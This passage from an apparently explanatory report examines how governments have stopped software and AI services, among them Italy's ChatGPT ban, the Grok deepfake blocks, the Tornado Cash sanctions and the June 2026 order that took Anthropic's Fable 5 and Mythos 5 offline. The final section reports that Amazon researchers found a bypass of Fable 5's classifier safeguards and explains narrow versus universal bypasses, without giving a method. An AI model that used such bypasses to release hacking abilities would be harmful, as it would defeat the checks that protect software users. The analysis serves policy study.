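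Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, first told the institute in May that it intended to order changes to the app's processing records and risk analysis. On 12 June it gave notice of a temporary ban in *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (2020). Its main objection, according to EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), was that the app was no longer proportionate. Few people in Norway were catching the virus by then, so the app's benefit was too small to justify tracking so many people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Datatilsynet also found the app collected more data than it needed and gave users too little choice about what they shared.

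The institute had until 23 June to reply, but it announced on 15 June that it would suspend the app and erase all the data. Data collection stopped the next day. The institute asked people to keep the app on their phones but disable it. Nobody had a way or a reason to evade the shutdown, because the app could not warn anyone without access to the institute's database.

The stop therefore began as a voluntary pause under threat of a ban. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* recounts that Datatilsynet formally imposed the ban in July. From then on, the institute could not have restarted the app on its own authority. The institute chose to delete the data, and it also discarded the app. On 21 December, the government launched a new app with the same name, which kept the records of contacts on people's phones.

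The institute never accepted the regulator's assessment, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*. In a statement from the institute (NIPH), its head, Camilla Stoltenberg, said that the stop would mean "poorer preparedness as we lose time in development and testing" and weaker control over the spread of the virus. She had a point, since infections rose again that autumn while Norway had no app. But Datatilsynet had to judge the app by its benefit in June, and an app used by fewer than one person in eight would have missed most contacts.

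### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' personal data and queries. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, looked into the service after press reports, and ten days later it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) gives four reasons:

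- OpenAI did not inform people about the data it had collected on them.
- It had no adequate legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, so children could receive answers unsuitable for them.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. The full board had to ratify the order within 30 days or it would lapse, and the board ratified it on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, although the investigation had barely begun. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and 60 days to challenge the order in court.

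OpenAI complied with the Garante's order by blocking users in Italy, as *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes. The order did not tell OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023). OpenAI could limit the block to Italy because it could tell roughly where its users were, whereas Anthropic took two models offline worldwide in response to the American order of June 2026.

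The order also covered Italians whose data OpenAI had used to train its model, but the block did not address this. The model kept running in the rest of the world, and the Garante did not ask OpenAI to retrain it.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the terms. The Garante would suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out seven measures, which were due by 30 April. For example, OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data for training, and let people object to that use. It had to let them correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. Users in Italy also had to state their age before they could regain access.

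OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan to verify users' ages by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, Fortune (2023) reported. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a form that let any European user keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

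The ban grounded a pure software product within Italy. The Garante used a power it already had, directed its order at a company able to comply, and set out what would end the ban. Its terms were far more specific than those California later gave Cruise, and officials could check most of them by opening OpenAI's website. They were also much easier to meet than the conditions for the 737 MAX, because OpenAI could satisfy them without changing how the model produced its answers. The age gate was also weak, since a ten-year-old could enter a false date of birth.

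### How many Italians got around it

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, often in another country, so the user appears to be there. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Google searches about VPNs in Italy with those in other EU countries. It estimated that on the first working day after the ban, Italian searches were 52 points higher than they would otherwise have been, on a scale where 100 is the peak for the period. Over the week, the average difference was about 21 points.

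Searches for VPNs don't show whether people went on to use one, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported the most widely quoted figure, a 400 percent increase in VPN use estimated by AtlasVPN, a company that sells VPNs. The daily figures that S News printed are for installations of the ten leading VPN apps. Installations averaged 4,213 a day in March and were 404 percent higher on 1 April, the busiest day, at about 21,000. Over four days, there were roughly 49,000 more than usual. These numbers are small for a country of 59 million people, though they leave out anyone who already had a VPN or used one built into a browser.

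Italians could also use OpenAI's model without a VPN through PizzaGPT, a website that passed their questions to the model over the connection OpenAI sells to software developers. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) found "pizzagpt" among the searches that rose fastest alongside ChatGPT.

The block was probably most effective at work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release software in the first two working days of the block, and then recovered. They think these programmers were busy finding a way around the ban. That is plausible, but three other measures of the programmers' output showed no clear change, and some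 may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated a smaller immediate productivity loss of 8.7 percent among Italian developers.

None of these sources reports how many people kept using ChatGPT, but the evidence suggests that the block kept out casual users and not determined ones. That may be enough for a privacy regulator, because OpenAI does not collect data from people who stay away. A block would be much less useful against a model that could help a single user do great harm, because that user would have a strong reason to install a VPN. Evading a block can also put privacy at risk, and some of the people whose posts Bolici and colleagues read worried that the ban was driving Italians to insecure VPN services.

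### The fine that did not survive

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It complained, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training and had not carried out the campaign ordered in April 2023.

A Rome court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong country's authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a single establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that establishment is located. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish office as that establishment from 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland at that point, even though the alleged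 violations were older. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The judgment did not affect the emergency order of 2023, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. The court also noted an exception that lets any national authority take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. Italy could therefore probably stop ChatGPT again, but the GDPR limits such measures to three months, and the Garante would have to show urgency. The 2023 stop led to changes within a month, while the fine took another year and a half and was then overturned.

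### Did the regulators punish paperwork?

OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy mostly by publishing notices and adding forms, which suggests that the Garante had shut down a useful service over paperwork. A few of the posts that Bolici and colleagues classified argued that ChatGPT must have been lawful all along because so little had changed. Critics more often called the ban authoritarian, or thought it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, Pollicino and De Gregorio name the ban's effectiveness and proportionality among the main questions it raised.

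The Garante answered in its order that people cannot object to a company's use of their data, or correct errors in it, if nobody has told them that the company has it. The complaint about children concerned what ChatGPT might say to them, which is a safety issue as much as a data issue. When ChatGPT came back, the Garante welcomed OpenAI's steps "to reconcile technological advancements with respect for the rights of individuals", as quoted by The Decoder.

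Datatilsynet's first letter about Smittestopp concerned documents, but it imposed the ban because the app was tracking hundreds of thousands of people for little benefit. The objection about paperwork therefore doesn't apply to this case.

The objection is partly right in the Garante's case. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the Garante did not explain in its order why the problem could not wait a few days for the full board. A deadline backed by the threat of a ban might have produced the same notices and forms without four weeks of disruption, as the regulator's notice was enough in Norway. However, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without those notices and forms, and it was negotiating with the Garante within a week of the order.

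### DeepSeek and the limits of a download ban

The Italian order worked because OpenAI accepted it. The Garante got a different response from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. The authority asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and whether it stored the data in China. Two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered both to stop processing Italians' data at once.

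By then the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which stopped new downloads, but the website reportedly still opened in Italy after the order. A ban on processing depends on the controller to comply, and a company with no office or staff in the country has less to fear from ignoring it. DeepSeek was also unwilling to agree with the Garante on terms for returning, like those the regulator had given OpenAI.

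South Korea's privacy regulator made a narrower request and got more cooperation. DeepSeek accepted its recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025 and acknowledged that it had not taken enough account of Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator could only advise users not to enter personal information.

The Korean measure was therefore a voluntary pause in distribution. It limited how many more people would send their data to DeepSeek but did not protect existing users. The freeze on Kotak's new customers similarly limited the load on the bank's systems. During the pause, the Korean regulator found that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

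Neither country's measure prevented people from running the model, because DeepSeek had published its weights. If an Italian company ran its own copy, no prompts would go to China, so most of the Garante's concern would disappear. If the Garante had instead been concerned about something the model could do, such as helping to write malicious software, the local copy would have been just as dangerous.

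### Grok in Southeast Asia

In late 2025 and early 2026, many people on Musk's social network X used Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed on Sunday (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). They were the first countries to do so, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). ContentAsia reports that the Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, after a multi-agency assessment that cited the Indonesian and Malaysian action.

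Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator enforces a law against obscene and grossly offensive material online. These rules suited the problem better than data protection would have, because the harm came from the images themselves. Unlike Italy's order against DeepSeek, they also let a government cut off access without waiting for the company to obey. A VPN can get around this kind of block too.

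Because of one image function, people in three countries lost access to all of Grok, including its ability to answer questions and write code. xAI could act more narrowly, and it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. In mid-January, as California and the British media regulator Ofcom were opening investigations, DW reported that X had announced further measures against sexualised images. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal to restrict a dangerous behaviour and leave the rest of a model running was at least partly technically possible here, because photo editing is a separate function that a company can limit or switch off.

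All three countries lifted their blocks in response to such measures. The Philippines did so after five days and Malaysia after nearly two weeks. In a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post (2026), the Malaysian regulator cited "additional preventive and security measures" without saying what they were. Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would restore access after X promised concrete steps to prevent misuse. The ministry said it would keep evaluating Grok and might suspend it again if it found violations, according to ContentAsia and RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

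Promises of this kind are harder to check than the notices Italy demanded of OpenAI. Anyone can see whether a website has a form, but testing a safeguard means trying many requests, and the company can change the model the next day. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI's platform still carried explicit AI-made images. The report suggests that the governments had accepted xAI's assurances too readily, though it does not prove that Grok was still making such images, since xAI may have failed to remove old ones.

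Elsewhere, legal action has targeted Grok's safeguards without seeking to shut the chatbot down. In July 2026, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had let users create sexual images of people without their consent (Outlook India, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, 2026). The order Asato wants would reach further than a national block if xAI changed the model itself, because the same model serves users in every country.

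In late January, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's images under the EU's law on online platforms. A separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. The January blocks support her doubts about new rules, since Indonesia acted within weeks under a regulation written before chatbots like Grok existed.

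## Kaspersky, TikTok and Tornado Cash: bans that work through suppliers and hosts

A country can try to cut a program off from the companies that supply or carry it, instead of blocking it for its own residents, as the United States has done. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian firm Kaspersky from updating its antivirus software on American computers, and Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the video app TikTok. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that no company operated and that hid where cryptocurrency came from.

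The government acted because of who controlled or used these programs, not because the programs were defective. An authority could still use the same methods against a dangerous AI product if its maker refused to cooperate, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

### Antivirus software without updates

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's security software on 20 June 2024 under rules that let it prohibit deals in information technology linked to a "foreign adversary" if they pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. This was the first ban under those rules, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky* (2024). The rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president wide power over foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

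The department based its case on what Russia could make Kaspersky do. Russian law requires the company to help the country's security service, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains, and Kaspersky did not dispute this. Antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system and can read everything on the machine, so Russia could use it to steal data or to plant malicious code through an update. Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately collect sensitive data on Americans and offered to change its US staffing and add technical safeguards. The department rejected the offer, partly because employees in Russia would still have had access to the software.

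The ban took effect in two stages:

- From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers.
- From 29 September, it could not send them updates or run its cloud service on their computers. Other companies could no longer resell its security software or build it into their own products.

Nobody switched the installed copies off, but antivirus software gets worse quickly without updates. It recognises much malicious software by comparing files with a list of signatures, patterns taken from known threats. Criminals keep writing new malicious programs, so a list that stops growing in September misses more of them every week. The antivirus software also stops receiving fixes for its own code, and a flaw in a program with such deep access is especially useful to an attacker.

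The department understood this danger, since one of its arguments for the ban was that Russia could withhold signature updates from chosen customers to leave them exposed. After 29 September, the ban itself cut off those updates for every American who kept the program. The delay of about three months gave people time to replace it, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) strongly encouraged them to do so.

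Replacing Kaspersky's software was also the only complete protection against Russia. An installed copy could still access the user's computer, and Moscow might order the company to send a malicious update regardless of American law. Yet the Commerce Department let people keep running the software, whereas CISA had ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. The department relied on users to remove Kaspersky's software as it became less useful.

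In September 2024 Kaspersky moved many American customers to UltraAV, another company's antivirus program, and some found that it had replaced Kaspersky's program without their doing anything. A maker that can replace its product through an update server can also remove it entirely, so an authority with power over the maker could order it to do so.

The Kaspersky ban was too slow to serve as an emergency stop. The Justice Department had asked for the review in August 2021, almost three years before the ban. The ban also set no conditions for Kaspersky's return, whereas the FAA gave Boeing a route back. Kaspersky could not have met the main objection by repairing its code, because the objection was to Russia's power over the company.

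### The law against TikTok's stores and hosts

TikTok had over 170 million users in the United States in 2024. Its owner, ByteDance, has operations in China, and US officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain the users' data or influence which videos they saw.

President Trump first tried to stop TikTok in August 2020 with an order based on IEEPA. Federal courts blocked its prohibitions before they took effect, finding that they went beyond what IEEPA allowed. ByteDance then spent two years negotiating safeguards with the government without reaching a final agreement. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which was written for such cases.

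The law makes it illegal for any company to provide services that "distribute, maintain, or update" TikTok in the United States while a foreign adversary controls it. That covers app stores, which distribute the app, and hosting companies, which run the computers it depends on. A company that violates the law can owe up to $5,000 for each user it helped access or update the app. If one host kept the service running for all 170 million users, the maximum penalty would be $850 billion, far more than any host could earn from TikTok.

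The ban was to begin on 19 January 2025, 270 days after the law passed. ByteDance could avoid or end it by selling the American business, if the president determined that the sale removed Chinese control and ended cooperation over the algorithm that picks videos. The president could delay the ban once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The justices accepted that the law would in effect ban TikTok, because nobody disputed that ByteDance could not sell it in time. But they found that keeping China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans was a good reason for the law, and was unrelated to what people said on the app.

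The justices stressed that the ruling was narrow. It would be of limited help to a government that wanted to ban a chatbot for what it told people, because the purpose of that ban would be harder to separate from the chatbot's content.

### A valid ban that went unenforced

By 17 January 2025 the US Supreme Court had upheld the law against TikTok, which carried large penalties and made clear whom it applied to, but the law kept the app offline for less than a day.

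On the day of the ruling, Fitzhenry (2025) noted in *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* that President Biden, who was to leave office the day after the deadline, had said he would not enforce it, and that his successor had promised a deal to save the app. TikTok still stopped working for American users late on Saturday 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their US stores. On Sunday, Trump promised to delay enforcement and protect companies that kept TikTok running. The service returned before many users had missed it, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). TikTok came back because of Trump's promise, although he would not have the power to keep it until he took office on Monday.

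Apple and Google were more cautious than the companies that hosted TikTok. They did not restore the app to their stores until 13 February, after the new attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be punished. Until then, users could not download or update the app from the stores, but those who already had it could watch videos as usual, because only the hosts could have stopped the service for them.

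On his first day in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, instead of using the single 90-day delay that Congress had allowed. He renewed the instruction several times during 2025. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, a joint venture with mainly American investors took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept a little under 20 percent.

The law arguably worked, because the American business did change hands and users lost almost nothing while the parties negotiated. ByteDance had refused to sell for years, and the threat of a ban probably helped change that. But the government had told Congress and the courts that Chinese access to Americans' data was a danger to national security. If so, users spent another year exposed to that danger. The president, who had declined to enforce the ban, also decided whether a sale met the law's conditions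 and the ban was no longer needed.

A ban addressed to suppliers works only while they expect it to be enforced. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX without much fear of a public backlash, since airlines could move many passengers to other aircraft. TikTok's users had more reason to object because no other app had the same videos and followers. A widely used AI model would probably have similar political protection, because rival models would only partly replace it for businesses that had built products on it.

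### A program without an operator

There was no company that the United States could order to stop Tornado Cash. It runs mainly on Ethereum, which is a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Ethereum also stores and runs programs called smart contracts, which anyone can trigger by sending them a transaction and paying a fee.

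Because the record is public, anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash breaks the trail by mixing deposits from many people:

1. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a shared pool, along with a coded record of a secret number.
2. Other users deposit exactly the same sum, so nobody can tell the deposits apart by size.
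3. Later, the first user proves mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
4. The smart contract checks the proof and pays 100 ether to a new address.

At first, the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove the pools. A contract like this is called immutable.

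The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), blacklisted Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. It alleged that people had used the program to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The listing barred Americans from using the program's website and 37 smart contracts without a licence. OFAC replaced the listing with a broader one that November.

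Dutch police also arrested one of Tornado Cash's developers, Alexey Pertsev, and the United States charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Prosecution might deter people from building similar tools, but the accused could not have switched off the pools.

### Why the court would not let the Treasury block the code

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. A district court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

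The case depended on the meaning of "property" in IEEPA, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Writing for the appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership normally includes the right to keep others from using it. He concluded that an immutable smart contract is not property because nobody can keep anyone from using it.

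The Treasury replied that its own rules define property to include contracts and services. The court held that the pools were neither. It reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and on the other side of a Tornado Cash deposit there is only code. Willett distinguished the pools from a vending machine, which the district court had used as an example of a standing offer to anyone with a coin. A vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, he wrote, while nobody could unplug these pools. The court also reasoned that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools were only a tool.

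The judges recognised that this left dangerous technology outside the Treasury's reach and told Congress to change the law if it wanted a different result. They did not rule on whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, and their reasoning did not protect smart contracts that someone can still change.

That distinction creates a bad incentive. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warned that developers who keep the ability to upgrade a contract may bring it within OFAC's power. Developers who want to keep their contracts out of reach of sanctions therefore have a reason to give up that ability, even though it would let them repair a flaw or shut out criminals.

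OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury cited the "novel legal and policy issues" of using sanctions against new technology, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* recounts that the Treasury also argued that the delisting made the lawsuit moot, which the users disputed. Semenov stayed on the list (OFAC, 2025) because he is a person whom the United States can sanction.

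### Use fell while the code kept running

The pools worked throughout, and people who could no longer reach them through the website could send instructions from a command line. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). The appeals court noted that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

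Most other people stopped using Tornado Cash. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found that transactions on Ethereum fell by about 72 percent. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found falls of more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains, including Ethereum. Activity recovered little, if at all, in the three months after the delisting.

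Companies had helped cause this without changing the code. Makers of digital wallets, the programs people use to hold and send cryptocurrency, removed access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings. Some firms that pass transactions to the network refused to carry requests to the pools. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner, stopped processing them. Use fell almost as steeply on the blockchains with weaker American ties. Cristodaro and colleagues think this may be because the same wallets serve all the blockchains.

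The two studies differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues calculated that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months, while Brownworth and colleagues found that value had risen in every pool except the one for the largest deposits. Both could be right if that pool had held most of the money, in which case the sanctions deterred the biggest depositors but left the program usable for smaller sums. Neither group could determine how many former users were criminals or how many had moved to other tools.

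Tornado Cash also depended on fewer companies than its design suggests. On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders assemble most of the blocks in which transactions become final. For the first year, the sanctions had little overall effect on builders, and the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. After the district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began to exclude these transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. If those two had also refused, Tornado Cash transactions would have taken longer, but any builder still willing could have processed them.

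The builders who changed their minds in 2023 had no stake in the dispute, and neither did Apple and Google when they acted cautiously in 2025. All of them were responding to their own legal risk. An authority may therefore achieve more by ruling clearly on what intermediaries may do than by listing the program itself.

### From the update server to no switch at all

The three cases differ most in how quickly whoever held the point of control could affect existing users. TikTok's hosts could stop the whole service at once, because every video came from their computers. Withholding Kaspersky's updates could only weaken installed copies gradually, though the company could also use its update server to remove them. An app store has less influence than either, since it mainly limits later installations.

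Wallet makers and builders could make Tornado Cash inconvenient to use, but nobody could stop it. The sanctions still did more lasting damage to its use than the TikTok law did to TikTok, even though only the TikTok law survived in court. Tornado Cash had far fewer users to defend it, and the Treasury kept its sanctions in place for two and a half years. Political will made up for some of the weak control over the program, but it did not stop users who were determined to continue.

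Tornado Cash also became less useful as people left. A mixer hides each person's money among other people's, so every departure makes the remaining users easier to trace. Fear of the sanctions drove some people away, and the weaker privacy then gave others a reason to leave. Kaspersky's software likewise depended on something outside its own code, because without updates it fell behind new threats.

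### How far a downloaded AI model resembles Tornado Cash

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker cannot recall it, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not recall their software. An authority could still discourage ordinary use by warning businesses that work with the model. Software companies, for example, might stop building products on it, much as the sanctions led wallet makers to drop Tornado Cash.

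But a downloaded model would probably lose much less of its usefulness. It works just as well when other users leave, and it does not need daily signatures. Its knowledge of recent events becomes dated, but a model that can help someone write malicious software this year can still do so next year, even if defenders have learned to stop some of that software.

Use of a downloaded model is also harder to detect, because a model on a private computer leaves no public record. Ethereum, by contrast, records every deposit publicly, which is how researchers could count 487 addresses in the first weeks of the sanctions.

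In another respect the model is easier to stop than an immutable smart contract, which no one can delete. A law could order everyone who holds a copy of the model to delete it, and large companies and universities would mostly obey. The reasoning in Van Loon would not apply straightforwardly, because a person can own a copy on their own machine and keep others from using it. The practical difficulty would be finding the holders who ignored the order.

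The greatest difference is the hardware. The user of a smart contract pays only a fee, because Ethereum's computers run it. A large model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, while a good laptop might have 32. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need 500. A server that can run such a model at a useful speed can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people would rent one from a cloud company or use a service that hosts the model for them.

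An authority could forbid those companies to run a named model, much as it could act against TikTok's hosts. Most users of the largest models would then lose access, even though the weights remained free to download. Enforcement would be harder than with TikTok, because a customer can rent a server without saying which model will run on it. The host would have to inspect what its customers do, and might still miss a retrained copy. Hosts in other countries might also refuse to cooperate.

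The cost of hardware is least likely to stop the users governments worry about most. The appeals court put the cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group at just under $1 billion, enough to buy thousands of such servers. A group that owns its server needs no wallet maker, builder or cloud company, so it depends on fewer outsiders than a user of Tornado Cash did. Smaller models already run on ordinary computers, so the price of hardware does almost nothing to help an authority restrict their use.

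## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the order of June 2026 and its lifting

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, so Anthropic could cut off every customer at once. It did so on the evening of 12 June 2026, less than five hours after the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

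Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The table shows who could use each model at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Open to the public | Open to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issued its order | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
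| 26 June | The department approved a partial return | Still off | Back for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls | Still off | No change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Open to the public again | Back, with wider access still under discussion |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to repair their own software before attackers find the flaws.

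Fable 5's safeguards depend heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It still expected people to find ways to bypass the safeguards, and had said at the launch that probably no company could prevent every bypass. It was relying on most bypasses being narrow, so that each would unlock only a single behaviour. Anthropic knew of no universal bypass, which would unlock a range of hacking abilities and be far more serious.

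Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. The White House had threatened export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials may therefore have wanted an order like this one before anyone had found a bypass.

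### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They directed him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

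At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the government had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials by phone, and the models stayed up past the deadline.

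The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He warned of civil and criminal penalties. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, he justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

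Lutnick did not describe the flaw that had prompted the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Both models were off by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model on general sale.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order left Anthropic free to serve Americans in the United States, but it was difficult to tell which users were American. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so serving a French engineer in Boston required a licence, just as serving one in Paris did.

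OpenAI was able to block ChatGPT in Italy using internet addresses, which show roughly where users are but not their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

Mythos 5 had only a few known partners, but each would have had to keep its foreign engineers away from the model, and technology companies employ many of them. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its own staff.

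With several weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to collect identity documents and keep serving the Americans who supplied them. The worldwide halt therefore resulted from the deadline as well as the order's scope.

Taking down both models was also what officials had asked for that afternoon. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government probably singled out foreigners only because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems likely. Using export control also meant that the government never had to justify taking the models away from Americans, because Anthropic did that itself.

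### How serious was the bypass?

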